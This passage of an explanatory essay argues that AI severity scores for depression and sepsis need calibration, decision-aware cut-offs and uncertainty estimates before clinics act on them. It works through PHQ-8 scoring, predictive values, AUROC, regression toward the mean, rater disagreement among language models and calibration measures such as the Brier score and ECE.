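# What AI clinical decision support needs beyond an accurate severity score

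## What a severity score says and what a clinical decision needs

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a particular patient. Many of the AI models that researchers build for this purpose produce a severity score, a number that rates how ill the patient is on a scale. There are many such models for depression alone. *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with 20 earlier ones on the same collection of interviews.

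After a patient gets a severity score, the clinic has to decide whether to treat them, refer them, monitor them or send them home, and any of these can cause harm. The people who build, test and use these tools disagree about how much the score helps with that decision and what else is needed before anyone acts on it.

### The PHQ-8

Many of the depression models predict a person's score on the Patient Health Questionnaire-8 (PHQ-8), which asks how often eight problems have bothered them over the past two weeks: loss of interest, low mood, bad sleep, tiredness, a changed appetite, feelings of failure, poor concentration, and moving unusually slowly or restlessly. An answer of "not at all" earns no points and "nearly every day" earns three, so the highest possible total is 24. The usual screening cut-off is 10, which *LongCounsel-8* (2026), a set of tests for AI models that track depression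 across counselling sessions, describes as the threshold for at least moderate depression. A longer version, the PHQ-9, adds a question about thoughts of death and self-harm and goes up to 27. The two are nearly interchangeable. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2019) pooled 54 studies with 16,742 participants and found a correlation of 0.996 between the totals.

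A high score is not a diagnosis. In a telephone survey of 198,678 people in the United States, 17,040 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) reports that only 49.7% of these high scorers had major depressive disorder, and another 23.9% had some other depressive disorder. These figures may overstate the questionnaire's accuracy, because the survey based its diagnoses on answers to the PHQ-8 itself, without an independent interview. Part of the gap comes from self-report. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* that a questionnaire cannot separate symptoms of depression from the same symptoms with another medical cause.

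### How a model arrives at a score

Developers train a model to reproduce known severity scores from other material. Tang and colleagues used data from 275 American adults who filled in the PHQ-8 and then talked to a virtual interviewer on video. Software removed the interviewer's voice and turned each of the participant's utterances into three sets of numbers, for the words, the sound of the voice and the movements of the face. A neural network learned from these to estimate the probability of each of the four possible answers to each of the eight questions. The estimated total score is the sum of the expected points for each question. The team trained the model on 163 interviews, tuned it on 56 and tested it on the remaining 56. Nearly all the useful information was in the words. Swapping transcripts between participants changed about four in five predictions, while swapping voice recordings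 changed none.

Severity estimates can also come from chats, clinicians' notes or video. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) estimated PHQ-9 scores from people's first week of chats with Ash, a commercial AI mental health tool, and cites an earlier model that used clinicians' notes on 48,594 patients. Models that use images usually take them from video. *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders* (Cenacchi, Richards and Cao, 2025) combined facial movement, gaze and head position with voice and text to sort people into five grades of depression.

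Developers often lead with the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimated score and the real one, whichever way the error goes. For $n$ patients with real scores $y_i$ and estimates $\hat{y}_i$,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

Suppose three patients score 4, 11 and 18 on the questionnaire, and a model predicts 7, 9 and 14. The errors are 3, 2 and 4 points, so the mean absolute error is 3. That is lower than the 3.30 of Tang and colleagues, which was the lowest among the systems they compared. But the smallest error, from 11 to 9, takes the second patient from above the cut-off to below it, and a clinic that goes by the cut-off would send them home.

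### Three different questions

A severity score measures how ill a patient is now. How likely a given event is and what the clinic should do are separate questions, and people can easily mistake the score for an answer to them.

A clinical decision may depend on how likely an event is, as well as on how ill the patient is now. In *When Performance is not Enough*, Roller, Budde and colleagues (2022) built a model that estimates a kidney transplant patient's risk of a severe infection within the next 90 days. It uses hospital records, including lab values, vital signs, diagnoses and medication. A patient can feel fine today and be at high risk, or be quite ill but stable. A severity score is also not a probability. A PHQ-8 total of 12 out of 24 does not mean a 12% or 50% chance of having depression. To get a probability, we need to know how often people who score 12 actually have the disorder.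 This is a matter of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens.

Even a well-founded probability doesn't settle a clinical decision, which also depends on the available actions and how much harm each kind of error does. ADNEX is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons at a cancer centre can use it to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, and doctors elsewhere can use it to decide whether to refer a woman to such a centre. Conservative surgery on a cancer may leave a deadly disease undertreated, while advanced surgery on a benign tumour puts a woman through a burdensome operation she did not need. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced possible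 cut-offs for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. So a woman with a 20% risk could get either operation, depending on how her surgeons weigh the two errors.

National recommendations on depression screening show the same thing. Tieleman and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening the general adult population. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) recommends against screening adults with a questionnaire and a cut-off, unless they have a history of depression or a clinician already suspects it. It bases this on evidence that such screening has little to no effect on health, though it rates the certainty of that evidence as very low. Whether to screen depends on whether people benefit after a positive result, which a better questionnaire, or a better model of the questionnaire, would not by itself settle.

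### A clinic with 1,000 patients

Picture a clinic that assesses 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill with the condition it is looking for. The share of people who have a condition is its prevalence, so here the prevalence is 10%. (In the American telephone survey, 8.6% of people scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8.) The clinic uses a tool that flags some patients and leaves the rest unflagged, with this result:

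| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 true positives | 90 false positives (false alarms) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives (missed cases) | 810 true negatives | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the tool flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of well people whom it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The clinic is imaginary, but these figures are close to the 59% sensitivity and 90% specificity that Tang and colleagues measured at the cut-off of 10, averaged over five training runs. When they averaged the predictions of those runs, the model missed 10 of the 21 people in the test group who had scored 10 or more, including three who had scored 16 to 19.

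Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among people whose condition is known, but clinic staff know only who has been flagged, so the relevant figures for them are the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill, 60 of 150, or 40%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are well, 810 of 850, or 95.3%.

The negative predictive value of 95.3% is misleadingly reassuring, because 40 of the 100 ill people went home without a flag. The figure is high mainly because most people who come to this clinic are well. A tool that flagged nobody would miss every case and still have a negative predictive value of 90%, since 900 of the 1,000 people are well. The real tool lowers the share of ill people among the unflagged, called the false omission rate, from 10% to 4.7%. Overall accuracy is misleading in the same way, since the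 tool is right about 870 people and a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 900.

The predictive values also move with prevalence, even if the tool stays exactly as it was. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the formula for the positive one:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

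In a clinic where 300 of 1,000 people are ill, the same tool's positive predictive value rises to 72% and its negative predictive value falls to 84%. Where only 20 in 1,000 are ill, the values are 11% and 99.1%. The tool misses 40% of the ill people in all three places. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test was repeatedly positive. The test had nearly 100% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, but only about 2 in 10,000 women like her carried the virus, so her chance of having it was around 4%.

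### Where to put the line

The 60% and 90% belong to one particular cut-off on the score. A lower line catches more ill people and raises more false alarms. Köse and colleagues, drawing on studies that checked the PHQ-9 against diagnostic interviews, list average sensitivity and specificity for each cut-off from 5 to 15. In the clinic with 100 ill people, three of those cut-offs would work out like this:

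| PHQ-9 cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 54% | 6 | 414 |
| 10 | 81% | 83% | 19 | 153 |
| 15 | 52% | 94% | 48 | 54 |

If every error counts the same, the best cutoff is 15, which produces the fewest errors in total. If a missed case counts for about four false alarms or more, 10 is better, and beyond about twenty, 5 is the best of the three. The scores can't determine how many false alarms a missed case should count for, because that depends on how much a patient whose case is missed suffers and on the burden a false alarm places on the patient and the clinic, which might be a ten-minute conversation or a course of drugs.

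Researchers often avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen well person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Tang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.89 on their test group. The clinic has 90,000 pairs of one ill and one well person (100 ill people times 900 well ones), and that value would mean the right order in about 80,000 of them. The AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks ill people above well ones, and it depends only on the order of the scores.

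Two models can therefore rank patients equally well and still lead to very different decisions in a clinic. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 language models rate 189 interviews on the PHQ-8 under many combinations of wording and scoring. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people, 30 of whom rated themselves 10 or higher, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30. Mistral would flag 80 and miss one, with 51 false alarms.

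### Five views of what makes the number safe to act on

Model developers tend to focus on the score itself, believing that an accurate enough score will support whatever decision comes next. Tieleman and colleagues, who work for the company behind Ash, argue along these lines from AUROCs above 0.80 at every cut-off they tried, though they also want further validation before anyone deploys alerts. Biostatisticians are more likely to ask for calibrated probabilities, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. Decision analysts hold that the cut-off must depend on the harm of each error, and they use a measure called net benefit to account for those harms. Van Calster and colleagues ask for both net benefit and calibration. Some machine-learning researchers favour abstention, where the model passes doubtful cases to a person instead of giving an answer. Clinicians often see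 their own review as the main safeguard, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues want scores that warn of deterioration in hospital patients to be a safety net under clinical judgement, never a replacement for it.

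## The view that an accurate score is enough

Developers' choices imply that an accurate severity score is all a clinic needs, though few say so outright. They train a model to match the questionnaire total as closely as possible, compare it with other models on average error, and then list screening, monitoring and triage as uses. There are good reasons to work this way.

### The case for a graded score

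A yes-or-no tool throws information away. Someone with a PHQ-9 total of 11 and someone with 18 both count as "yes" at the cut-off of 10. The usual bands call 11 moderate and 18 moderately severe, and a clinician might well offer the two people different care. (The other bands are minimal, 0 to 4, mild, 5 to 9, and severe, 20 to 27.)

Tieleman and colleagues give the best evidence that a model can estimate severity across the whole PHQ-9 scale. They adapted an open language model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to estimate a user's PHQ-9 total from their chats with Ash. On 422 users held out of training, the estimates were off by 3.98 points on average. The AUROC was 0.88 at the cut-off of 10 and stayed above 0.80 at every cut-off from 3 to 24. About 88% of the estimates fell in the right severity band or the one next to it. Some of the remaining error may come from the questionnaires. Another language model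 audited 750 transcripts for the team and found passages that contradicted the person's own PHQ-9 score in 10.1% of them.

A score from conversation can also track people who stop filling in forms. Tieleman and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight remote health studies, with more than 100,000 participants, in which the median participant stayed for 5.5 days. They also cite a study in which people who were more depressed at the start dropped out sooner, so the remaining data made the group look better than it was. A model that estimates severity whenever someone talks to the app would fill some of those gaps.

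Hospital doctors already act on numbers of this kind. They measure the severity of sepsis, which is organ failure brought on by infection, with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which adds up points for failing organs. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a model hospital policy from March 2020 for times when critical care runs short. The policy sorts patients into four bands by SOFA score and gives priority to the band most likely to survive. If a sum of organ points can guide decisions that serious, a more accurate score from a model ought to be able to guide them too.

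A graded score also lets the clinic choose the cut-off. Tieleman and colleagues point out that a clinic could raise it above 10 to get fewer false alarms, without retraining the model. This division of labour is attractive because the developers answer a factual question about the patient and the clinic decides how cautious to be.

Cenacchi and colleagues make this argument most directly. Earlier systems had near-perfect reported results, but they only sorted interviews into depressed and not depressed. The team argues that a model should predict the severity of depression because care depends on it. Their model assigns the correct one of five severity grades about 85% of the time, and most of its errors are one grade off.

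That 85% is probably too high. The team pooled two collections of interviews, DAIC-WOZ and its extension E-DAIC, and lists 405 depression labels. But E-DAIC includes the DAIC-WOZ interviews, so the two hold only 275 people between them, and at least 130 of the labels appear to be duplicates. If the same person's interview was used in both training and testing, the model could do well just by recognising the person. This might also explain how the team got 83% accuracy from voices alone, when Tang and colleagues found almost nothing useful in the voices from the same interviews. The case for severity grades over a yes or no doesn't depend on this figure, but the figure is weak evidence that a model can assign them.

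### Whom SIGMA misses

SIGMA, Tang and colleagues' model for estimating PHQ-8 totals from interviews, is a fair test of the view because it does so well on the measures developers care about. Its average error is 3.30 points, compared with 3.76 for the best earlier system on the same 275 interviews. Its concordance correlation coefficient is 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier system. This coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when the estimates have the wrong average or too narrow a range. Earlier systems tended to do well on only one of these two measures.

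The model also missed 10 of the 21 people in the test group who had reached the cut-off of 10. With so few such people, its sensitivity of 59% and AUROC of 0.89 are both rough estimates. The AUROC was only 0.76 on the 56 people the team had used for tuning, although a model usually does better on its tuning data.

SIGMA tended to overestimate low scores and underestimate high ones, giving people who had scored 0 to 4 about 2.4 points too many on average and people who had scored 10 to 19 about 2.3 to 2.5 points too few. For every extra point on the real questionnaire, its estimate rose by only 0.67 points. Its errors were largest, averaging 4.6 points, for the ten people who had scored 15 to 19. Only two people in the test group had scored 20 or more, too few to tell how the model does on the most severe cases.

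Near the cut-off, this underestimate decides who gets seen. Someone who scored 12 and gets the typical underestimate of 2.4 points is given 9.6, which is below the cut-off, even though the error is smaller than SIGMA's average.

Lowering the cut-off might help, but finding the right one requires patients whose real scores are known. Researchers validated the cut-off of 10 on people's own answers to the questionnaire, and it may not be right for a model's narrower scale. An AUROC of 0.89 suggests that a better cut-off exists. Tang and colleagues looked for one using their tuning group, but it did no better on the test group, which they attribute to the small sample. A clinic relying on the score would therefore have to find a cut-off itself, which the developers could not do with 56 labelled interviews.

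### Why training pulls scores towards the middle

Suppose five people give interviews that a model cannot tell apart, and their questionnaire totals are 4, 6, 8, 12 and 15. The model has to give all five the same score. Training usually minimises the squared error, which is lowest at the average, 9, where the squared errors add up to 80. At 10 they would add up to 85. Training therefore pushes the model towards 9, which leaves the people with 12 and 15 unflagged, although a score of 10 would flag them (along with three false alarms).

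The same thing happens on a larger scale. The best prediction by squared error is the average real score $y$ among people with the same input $x$, which we can write as $\hat{y} = \operatorname{E}[y \mid x]$. The spread of the real scores then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat{y}) + \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)]$$

The last term is the spread that remains among people who look the same to the model. Unless the interview settles the score completely, this term is above zero, and the predictions must vary less than the real scores do. For such an ideal predictor, the slope of predicted on real scores equals the square of the correlation between them. SIGMA's correlation is 0.78, which gives a slope of 0.61, and its actual slope is 0.67. So the squeeze in SIGMA's scores is about what we should expect from a well-trained model with this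 much information. (Its training does not minimise squared error directly, but the total it reports is an expected value, which is also an average.)

*A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) proves that models that minimise mean squared error pull their predictions toward the average, using the prediction of people's age from brain images as its example. Noisy inputs add to this pull. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) derives that the size of this effect depends only on how large the measurement error in the input is, relative to the spread of the true values. In a straight-line fit, error with as much spread as the signal halves the slope. Noise in the labels, here the questionnaire scores, only adds scatter. What a person mentions in one interview is a noisy sign of how they have felt over two weeks,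 so cleaner questionnaires alone would not remove the pull.

A model's scores tend towards the average of the people it learned from, so whom its errors harm depends on where the cut-off lies relative to that average. Ash's users had an average PHQ-9 of 15.95, well above the cut-off of 10, and the model by Tieleman and colleagues tends to score people at or above that cut-off, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%. It placed 10 of the 29 users with minimal symptoms in the moderate band or higher. The same tendency lowers scores at the top of the scale, where the model placed only 51 of the 127 users with severe depression in the severe band. A service that made urgent calls only to people in that band would miss 60% of those it meant to call. SIGMA and this model have almost the same AUROC at the cut-off of 10, but they make opposite mistakes there.

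Developers can choose a different training objective. *EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026) added a penalty that applies only when a person's real PHQ-8 total is 10 or more and the estimate is below 10, and that grows with the shortfall. On counselling sessions generated by language models, the penalty cut the share of missed cases by 40.4% and raised the average error by 5.0%, though the size of the gain may not carry over to patients. The version that misses fewer people would rank lower on average error, so a team competing on that measure has no reason to build it.

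### From a predicted score to a risk

Stretching SIGMA's scores would not solve the clinic's problem. The scores look squeezed when we group people by their real score and compare the predictions, but a clinic starts from the prediction and wants to know the real score. In that direction SIGMA does quite well. Its correlation and the spread of its scores imply that real totals rise by about 0.9 points for each predicted point, close to one for one. But a group of people who average 9 includes plenty who score 12, and the clinic has to decide about each of them.

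To decide, it needs the chance that this person's real total is 10 or more. Suppose that the real totals of people with the same prediction $\mu$ follow a bell curve around it, with standard deviation $\sigma$. This is a simplification, since real totals are whole numbers between 0 and 24. Then

$$P(y \ge 10) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{10 - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. For a predicted score of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, the line is 1.5 standard deviations away and the chance is 7%. With a standard deviation of 5, the line is only 0.6 standard deviations away and the chance is 27%. Here are some other cases:

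| Predicted score | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 4 | Standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 7% | 12% |
| 7 | 7% | 23% | 27% |
| 9 | 31% | 40% | 42% |
| 13 | 93% | 77% | 73% |

SIGMA's typical error corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4, so a patient with a predicted score of 7 would have roughly a one in four chance of truly scoring at or above the cutoff of 10. A clinic that assumed all such patients were below the cutoff would be wrong about many of them.

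Uncertainty can also change the order of patients. Someone with a predicted score of 4 and a standard deviation of 5 has a 12% chance of being above the cutoff, while someone with a predicted score of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 7% chance. Their standard deviations could easily differ this much if the first patient gave one-word answers and the second talked for an hour. Sorting by predicted score would put them in the wrong order, and the average error over the whole test group can't show this because it doesn't measure how uncertain the model is about either person.

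SIGMA estimates the probability of each answer, which provides some of the missing information, but it reports only the total score. Even a correct probability that the total reaches 10 would not be the probability of having depression.

### Ratings that depend on the rater

So far we have treated the score as a measurement of the patient, with some error. Lin tested whether this holds for language models that rate depression without training on labelled patients. The analysis was fixed in advance, and 880 "raters" rated the same interviews. Each rater was a different combination of model, wording, answer format, transcript view and scoring rule.

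Lin then asked how much of the variation in scores came from the patients. Among the 330 raters that added up the eight symptoms from the models' answer probabilities, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance and stable differences between patients explained 10.5%. The patients' share rises to only 31% even if we include every component that involves the patient, such as one model scoring a particular person as more depressed than other models do. The remaining 69% is due to the rater alone.

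Two randomly chosen raters, both with an AUROC of at least 0.70, disagreed on 40% of the participants, and no participant got the same verdict from all 880 raters. One participant had a PHQ-8 total of 5, but half of the raters put that person at 10 or above. Some of the disagreement has nonmedical causes. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by 21 percentage points in the median model and by 85 in the most extreme case.

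Much of the disagreement comes from raters that consistently score people too high or too low. Near the middle of the range, each point by which a rater overestimates people on average adds about 13 flagged people per 100. These errors don't affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank people. A clinic can correct much of the disagreement by adjusting the cutoff for each rater. With 40 labelled participants, Lin raised the share of correct decisions from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement to 20%. The remaining disagreement comes from raters that rank people differently, which adjusting the cutoffs cannot fix.

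A defender of accurate scores can object that these raters were never accurate. Lin's models were not trained on labelled patients, whereas SIGMA learned from 163 interviews and the Ash model from 3,111 users with real scores. Such training does correct a constant offset in the scores for people like those in the training data. I would give this objection more weight if the disagreement had disappeared among the good raters. It did fall a lot, to 12%, among the 75 raters whose AUROC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70, but for about 53% of participants, at least two of those 75 still gave opposite decisions.

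The models were also small by current standards, with at most 21 billion parameters, and they answered without written reasoning. The larger models in the study ranked people better but were no better at setting the cutoff. Frontier models might do better on both. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so we can't tell how their disagreement would compare with the models'. When Lin ran the same analysis on 86 new interviews, two raters with an AUROC of at least 0.70 again disagreed on 40% of people.

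### Patients with the same score

Even a perfectly measured score can be inadequate if patients who share it face different risks. Zhu and colleagues studied this in adults with sepsis at three health systems in Massachusetts, Georgia and Pennsylvania. They used SOFA-2, the recent update of SOFA, and asked whether anything in patients' routine records could distinguish those with the same total score.

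One index combined 20 neural networks trained on 23,293 admissions to a Massachusetts hospital to predict death in hospital or discharge to a hospice. Its inputs were 43 routine items such as vital signs, lab results and age. It was then applied unchanged to 10,821 other patients from the same hospital, 8,733 in Georgia and 3,779 in Pennsylvania.

The main measure was an AUROC that compares only patients with the same SOFA-2 total. It is the chance that, of two such patients, the one who died or went to a hospice had the higher predicted risk. SOFA-2 itself scores 0.5 by definition, since it gives both patients the same number. A day after admission to intensive care, the index reached 0.71 to 0.79 across the three sites. Measures a doctor might otherwise use to break a tie, such as age, blood lactate or the older APACHE II severity score, never exceeded 0.65.

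The differences were large enough that some patients with low severity scores had worse outcomes than others with much higher scores. In Massachusetts, 17.2% of patients with a SOFA-2 total of 3 who were in the top third of the index died or went to a hospice, compared with 8.5% of patients with a total of 11 who were in the bottom third.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated the crisis policy on these records, with enough critical care for about 80% of patients. Replacing SOFA-2 with a version of the index that ignored age, sex and weight reduced the number of eventual survivors turned away by 15.5 per 1,000 patients. All of these patients actually received intensive care, so we can't tell from the simulation how many lives the change would save.

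Some of this is unfair to SOFA-2. Its developers designed it mainly to describe how badly organs are failing, and the hospital records lacked some of its inputs, including urine output and delirium. The index is also a score, so I think the study partly supports the view that an accurate score is enough. But the index did better because the team trained it on patient outcomes, while SOFA-2 adds up how ill patients are now. Matching the SOFA-2 total more closely would not have helped, since a model that reproduced it perfectly would have tied on every pair.

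### Following a patient over time

The two depression teams differ on tracking. Tieleman and colleagues list it among the uses a graded score can support. Tang and colleagues think the compression of SIGMA's scores makes it better suited in the near term to screening than to following change in one person.

These figures support Tang and colleagues. Clinicians generally treat a change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as meaningful, and the Ash model's average error is about 4. If SIGMA's slope of 0.67 also held within one person over time, a real improvement of 5 points would appear as a little over 3 points. Errors may partly cancel if a model misjudges the same person in the same way each time, but neither team has measured this. Tieleman and colleagues ask for further validation against real change within users.

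Software updates are another problem. When Lin ran one of the models, Qwen2.5 7B, in a compressed form with different software and otherwise identical settings, 21% of the decisions changed in the median case. A patient's score may therefore drop after an update even if the patient hasn't improved. In the sepsis study, too, the change in a patient's SOFA-2 total since the first hour in intensive care separated patients with equal totals no better than networks that Zhu and colleagues had deliberately trained on scrambled outcomes.

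### Where a score is enough

A severity score works best when the decision only requires ranking people. If a service has 20 assessment appointments and 100 people waiting, it can see the 20 with the highest scores. Those 20 people would be the same even if the scale were compressed or its zero were misplaced. The choice of model still matters. When Lin gave every rater the same number of places to fill, two raters with an AUROC of at least 0.70 disagreed about 18% of people, and one did not select 30% of the people the other selected.

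A score can rank patients correctly by severity without settling what to do for an individual patient, such as whether someone with a predicted 7 can go home. The developers themselves acknowledge much of this. Tieleman and colleagues want better calibration at the severe end of the scale, and Tang and colleagues say that nobody should treat SIGMA as a diagnostic system. Cenacchi and colleagues, who make the strongest argument for graded severity, also ask for calibrated probabilities, cut-offs that weigh benefit against harm, and a confidence flag that makes human review mandatory.

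## The view that the score must become a calibrated probability

Biostatisticians who study clinical prediction models start from the treatment decision the model will inform. If a clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk is 10% or more, those predictions have to match patients' actual risk, and a model that ranks patients very well can still get their risk badly wrong.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues make the fullest case for calibrated probabilities. They belong to a working group of STRATOS, an international initiative that writes guidance on statistical methods for medical research. Their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), assesses 32 performance measures and warns against 15 of them.

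Proponents' simplest argument is a thought experiment with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, which has an AUROC of 0.91. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the women would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would still be 0.91. But a woman with a 90% risk of cancer would now get 0.9%, and a surgeon using any sensible cut-off would give her the conservative operation.

A simulation in the same guidance shows the same effect with less extreme distortion. In 2,000 simulated groups of 1,000 patients, a model that gave each patient's true risk had an AUROC of 0.746. The simulation then distorted the model's output, pushing every risk below 10% towards zero and every other risk towards 100%. The AUROC was still 0.746, but the probabilities were now off by 47 percentage points on average.

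Real models have this problem too. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) cites a study of the Framingham score, which estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk. The score overestimated risk among patients of British general practices so much that doctors using cut-offs of about 20% or higher would have done better without it.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last, and illustrate them with the ADNEX model. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019 who had surgery, 434 of whom (49%) had a malignant tumour.

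**Mean calibration** requires only that the average prediction match the share of people who have the event. The usual check is the observed-to-expected ratio. For patients $i$ with outcomes $y_i$ (1 for the event, 0 for none) and predicted probabilities $\hat{p}_i$,

$$\text{O:E} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i \hat{p}_i}$$

ADNEX had a ratio of observed to expected cancers of 1.23. Its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434, so on average it underestimated the risk.

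The calibration intercept measures the same fault on another scale, the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds: $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 10% has a logit of about −2.2 and 90% of about +2.2. The intercept $\alpha$ is the amount we would have to add to the logit of every prediction to make the average right:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(y=1) = \alpha + \operatorname{logit}(\hat{p})$$

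ADNEX underestimated risk by an average of 0.81 on the log-odds scale. Correcting for this raises a predicted risk of 5% to 11%, 10% to 20% and 50% to 69%. A surgeon with a 10% cut-off would therefore have chosen the wrong operation, by their own standard, for women with predicted risks between 5% and 10%.

**Weak calibration** also requires the right amount of spread. A model that has learned the quirks of its training data tends to be too sure of itself, with predictions too close to 0 and 100%. To check for this, statisticians let the data choose a multiplier as well:

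$$\operatorname{logit} P(y=1) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(\hat{p})$$

The multiplier $\beta$ is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of zero, people with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of 75%, and people with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of 25%. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are not extreme enough. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread of its predictions was about right.

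By "calibration", most people mean **moderate calibration**, in which predictions match observed frequencies at every value, not only on average. A calibration plot checks this by showing predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. ADNEX's curve lay above the diagonal almost everywhere, so the model underestimated risk at almost every level of predicted probability.

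**Strong calibration** requires the probabilities to be right for every combination of the model's inputs, such as every pairing of age and tumour size. Van Calster and colleagues consider it unachievable in practice.

Even moderate calibration doesn't make a model useful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns everyone the overall frequency of the event. In the clinic with 100 ill people among 1,000, a tool that gave every patient a 10% probability would be perfectly calibrated but help nobody. The statisticians therefore want calibration as well as discrimination.

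### Putting the error in one number

Developers often want a single figure for how good the probabilities are. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the prediction and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Predicting a 20% risk for a patient who has the event adds 0.64 to the sum used to calculate the Brier score, and predicting it for one who doesn't adds 0.04. Lower scores are better, but the scale depends on prevalence. A tool that predicts the prevalence for every patient scores 0.25 where half the patients are ill and 0.09 where a tenth are. ADNEX scored 0.133 against a baseline of 0.25. The Brier score also mixes discrimination with calibration, so a developer can't tell from a poor score which of them to fix.

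The expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The analyst sorts patients into groups, or bins, by predicted probability. In each bin $g$ of $N_g$ patients, the analyst compares the average prediction $\bar{p}_g$ with the observed frequency $\bar{y}_g$ and then averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{N_g}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_g - \bar{y}_g\right|$$

ADNEX had an ECE of 0.091, an average gap of about 9 percentage points.

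This is the most popular calibration measure in machine learning, but it is easy to misread because the result depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin holds 100 people given 11% whose true risk is 19%, and 100 people given 19% whose true risk is 11%. The average prediction and the observed frequency are both 15%, so the bin adds nothing to the error. But a clinic with a treatment cut-off of 15% would treat the 100 lower-risk people and leave the 100 higher-risk people untreated.

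Small samples cause the opposite problem, making a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If ten people in a bin each have a true risk of 30% and the model gives them 30%, exactly three of them fall ill only about 27% of the time. The rest of the time, chance alone produces a gap of at least 10 percentage points. In Van Calster and colleagues' simulation, even the model that predicted the true risks had an average ECE of 0.033 with 1,000 patients.

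The guidance wrongly classes the expected calibration error (ECE) as strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities can give the best value. The useless tool that gives everyone the prevalence also has an ECE of about zero. Flores and colleagues note that critics of the ECE have long made this objection. Van Calster and colleagues' recommendation is still sound. They prefer a smoothed calibration plot with confidence intervals to any summary number, partly because a summary hides whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk, and a model can do both at different levels of risk.

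### From a raw score to a probability

To turn a severity score into a probability, an analyst needs the model's scores for a group of patients like those the clinic will see, and an outcome for each patient determined independently of the model. For depression, that outcome would come from a diagnostic interview, not the questionnaire.

The commonest method is logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers know as Platt scaling. It fits a curve with two parameters to the score $s$:

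$$P(y=1 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs)}}$$

Suppose that for estimated PHQ-8 totals the fit gives $a = -4$ and $b = 0.3$, values invented here to show the arithmetic. An estimated total of 7 then gives a probability of 13%, 9 gives 21%, 12 gives 40% and 18 gives 80%. If the model already produces probabilities, the analyst replaces $s$ with their logits, which $a$ shifts and $b$ scales. With very little data, fitting only $a$ is safer.

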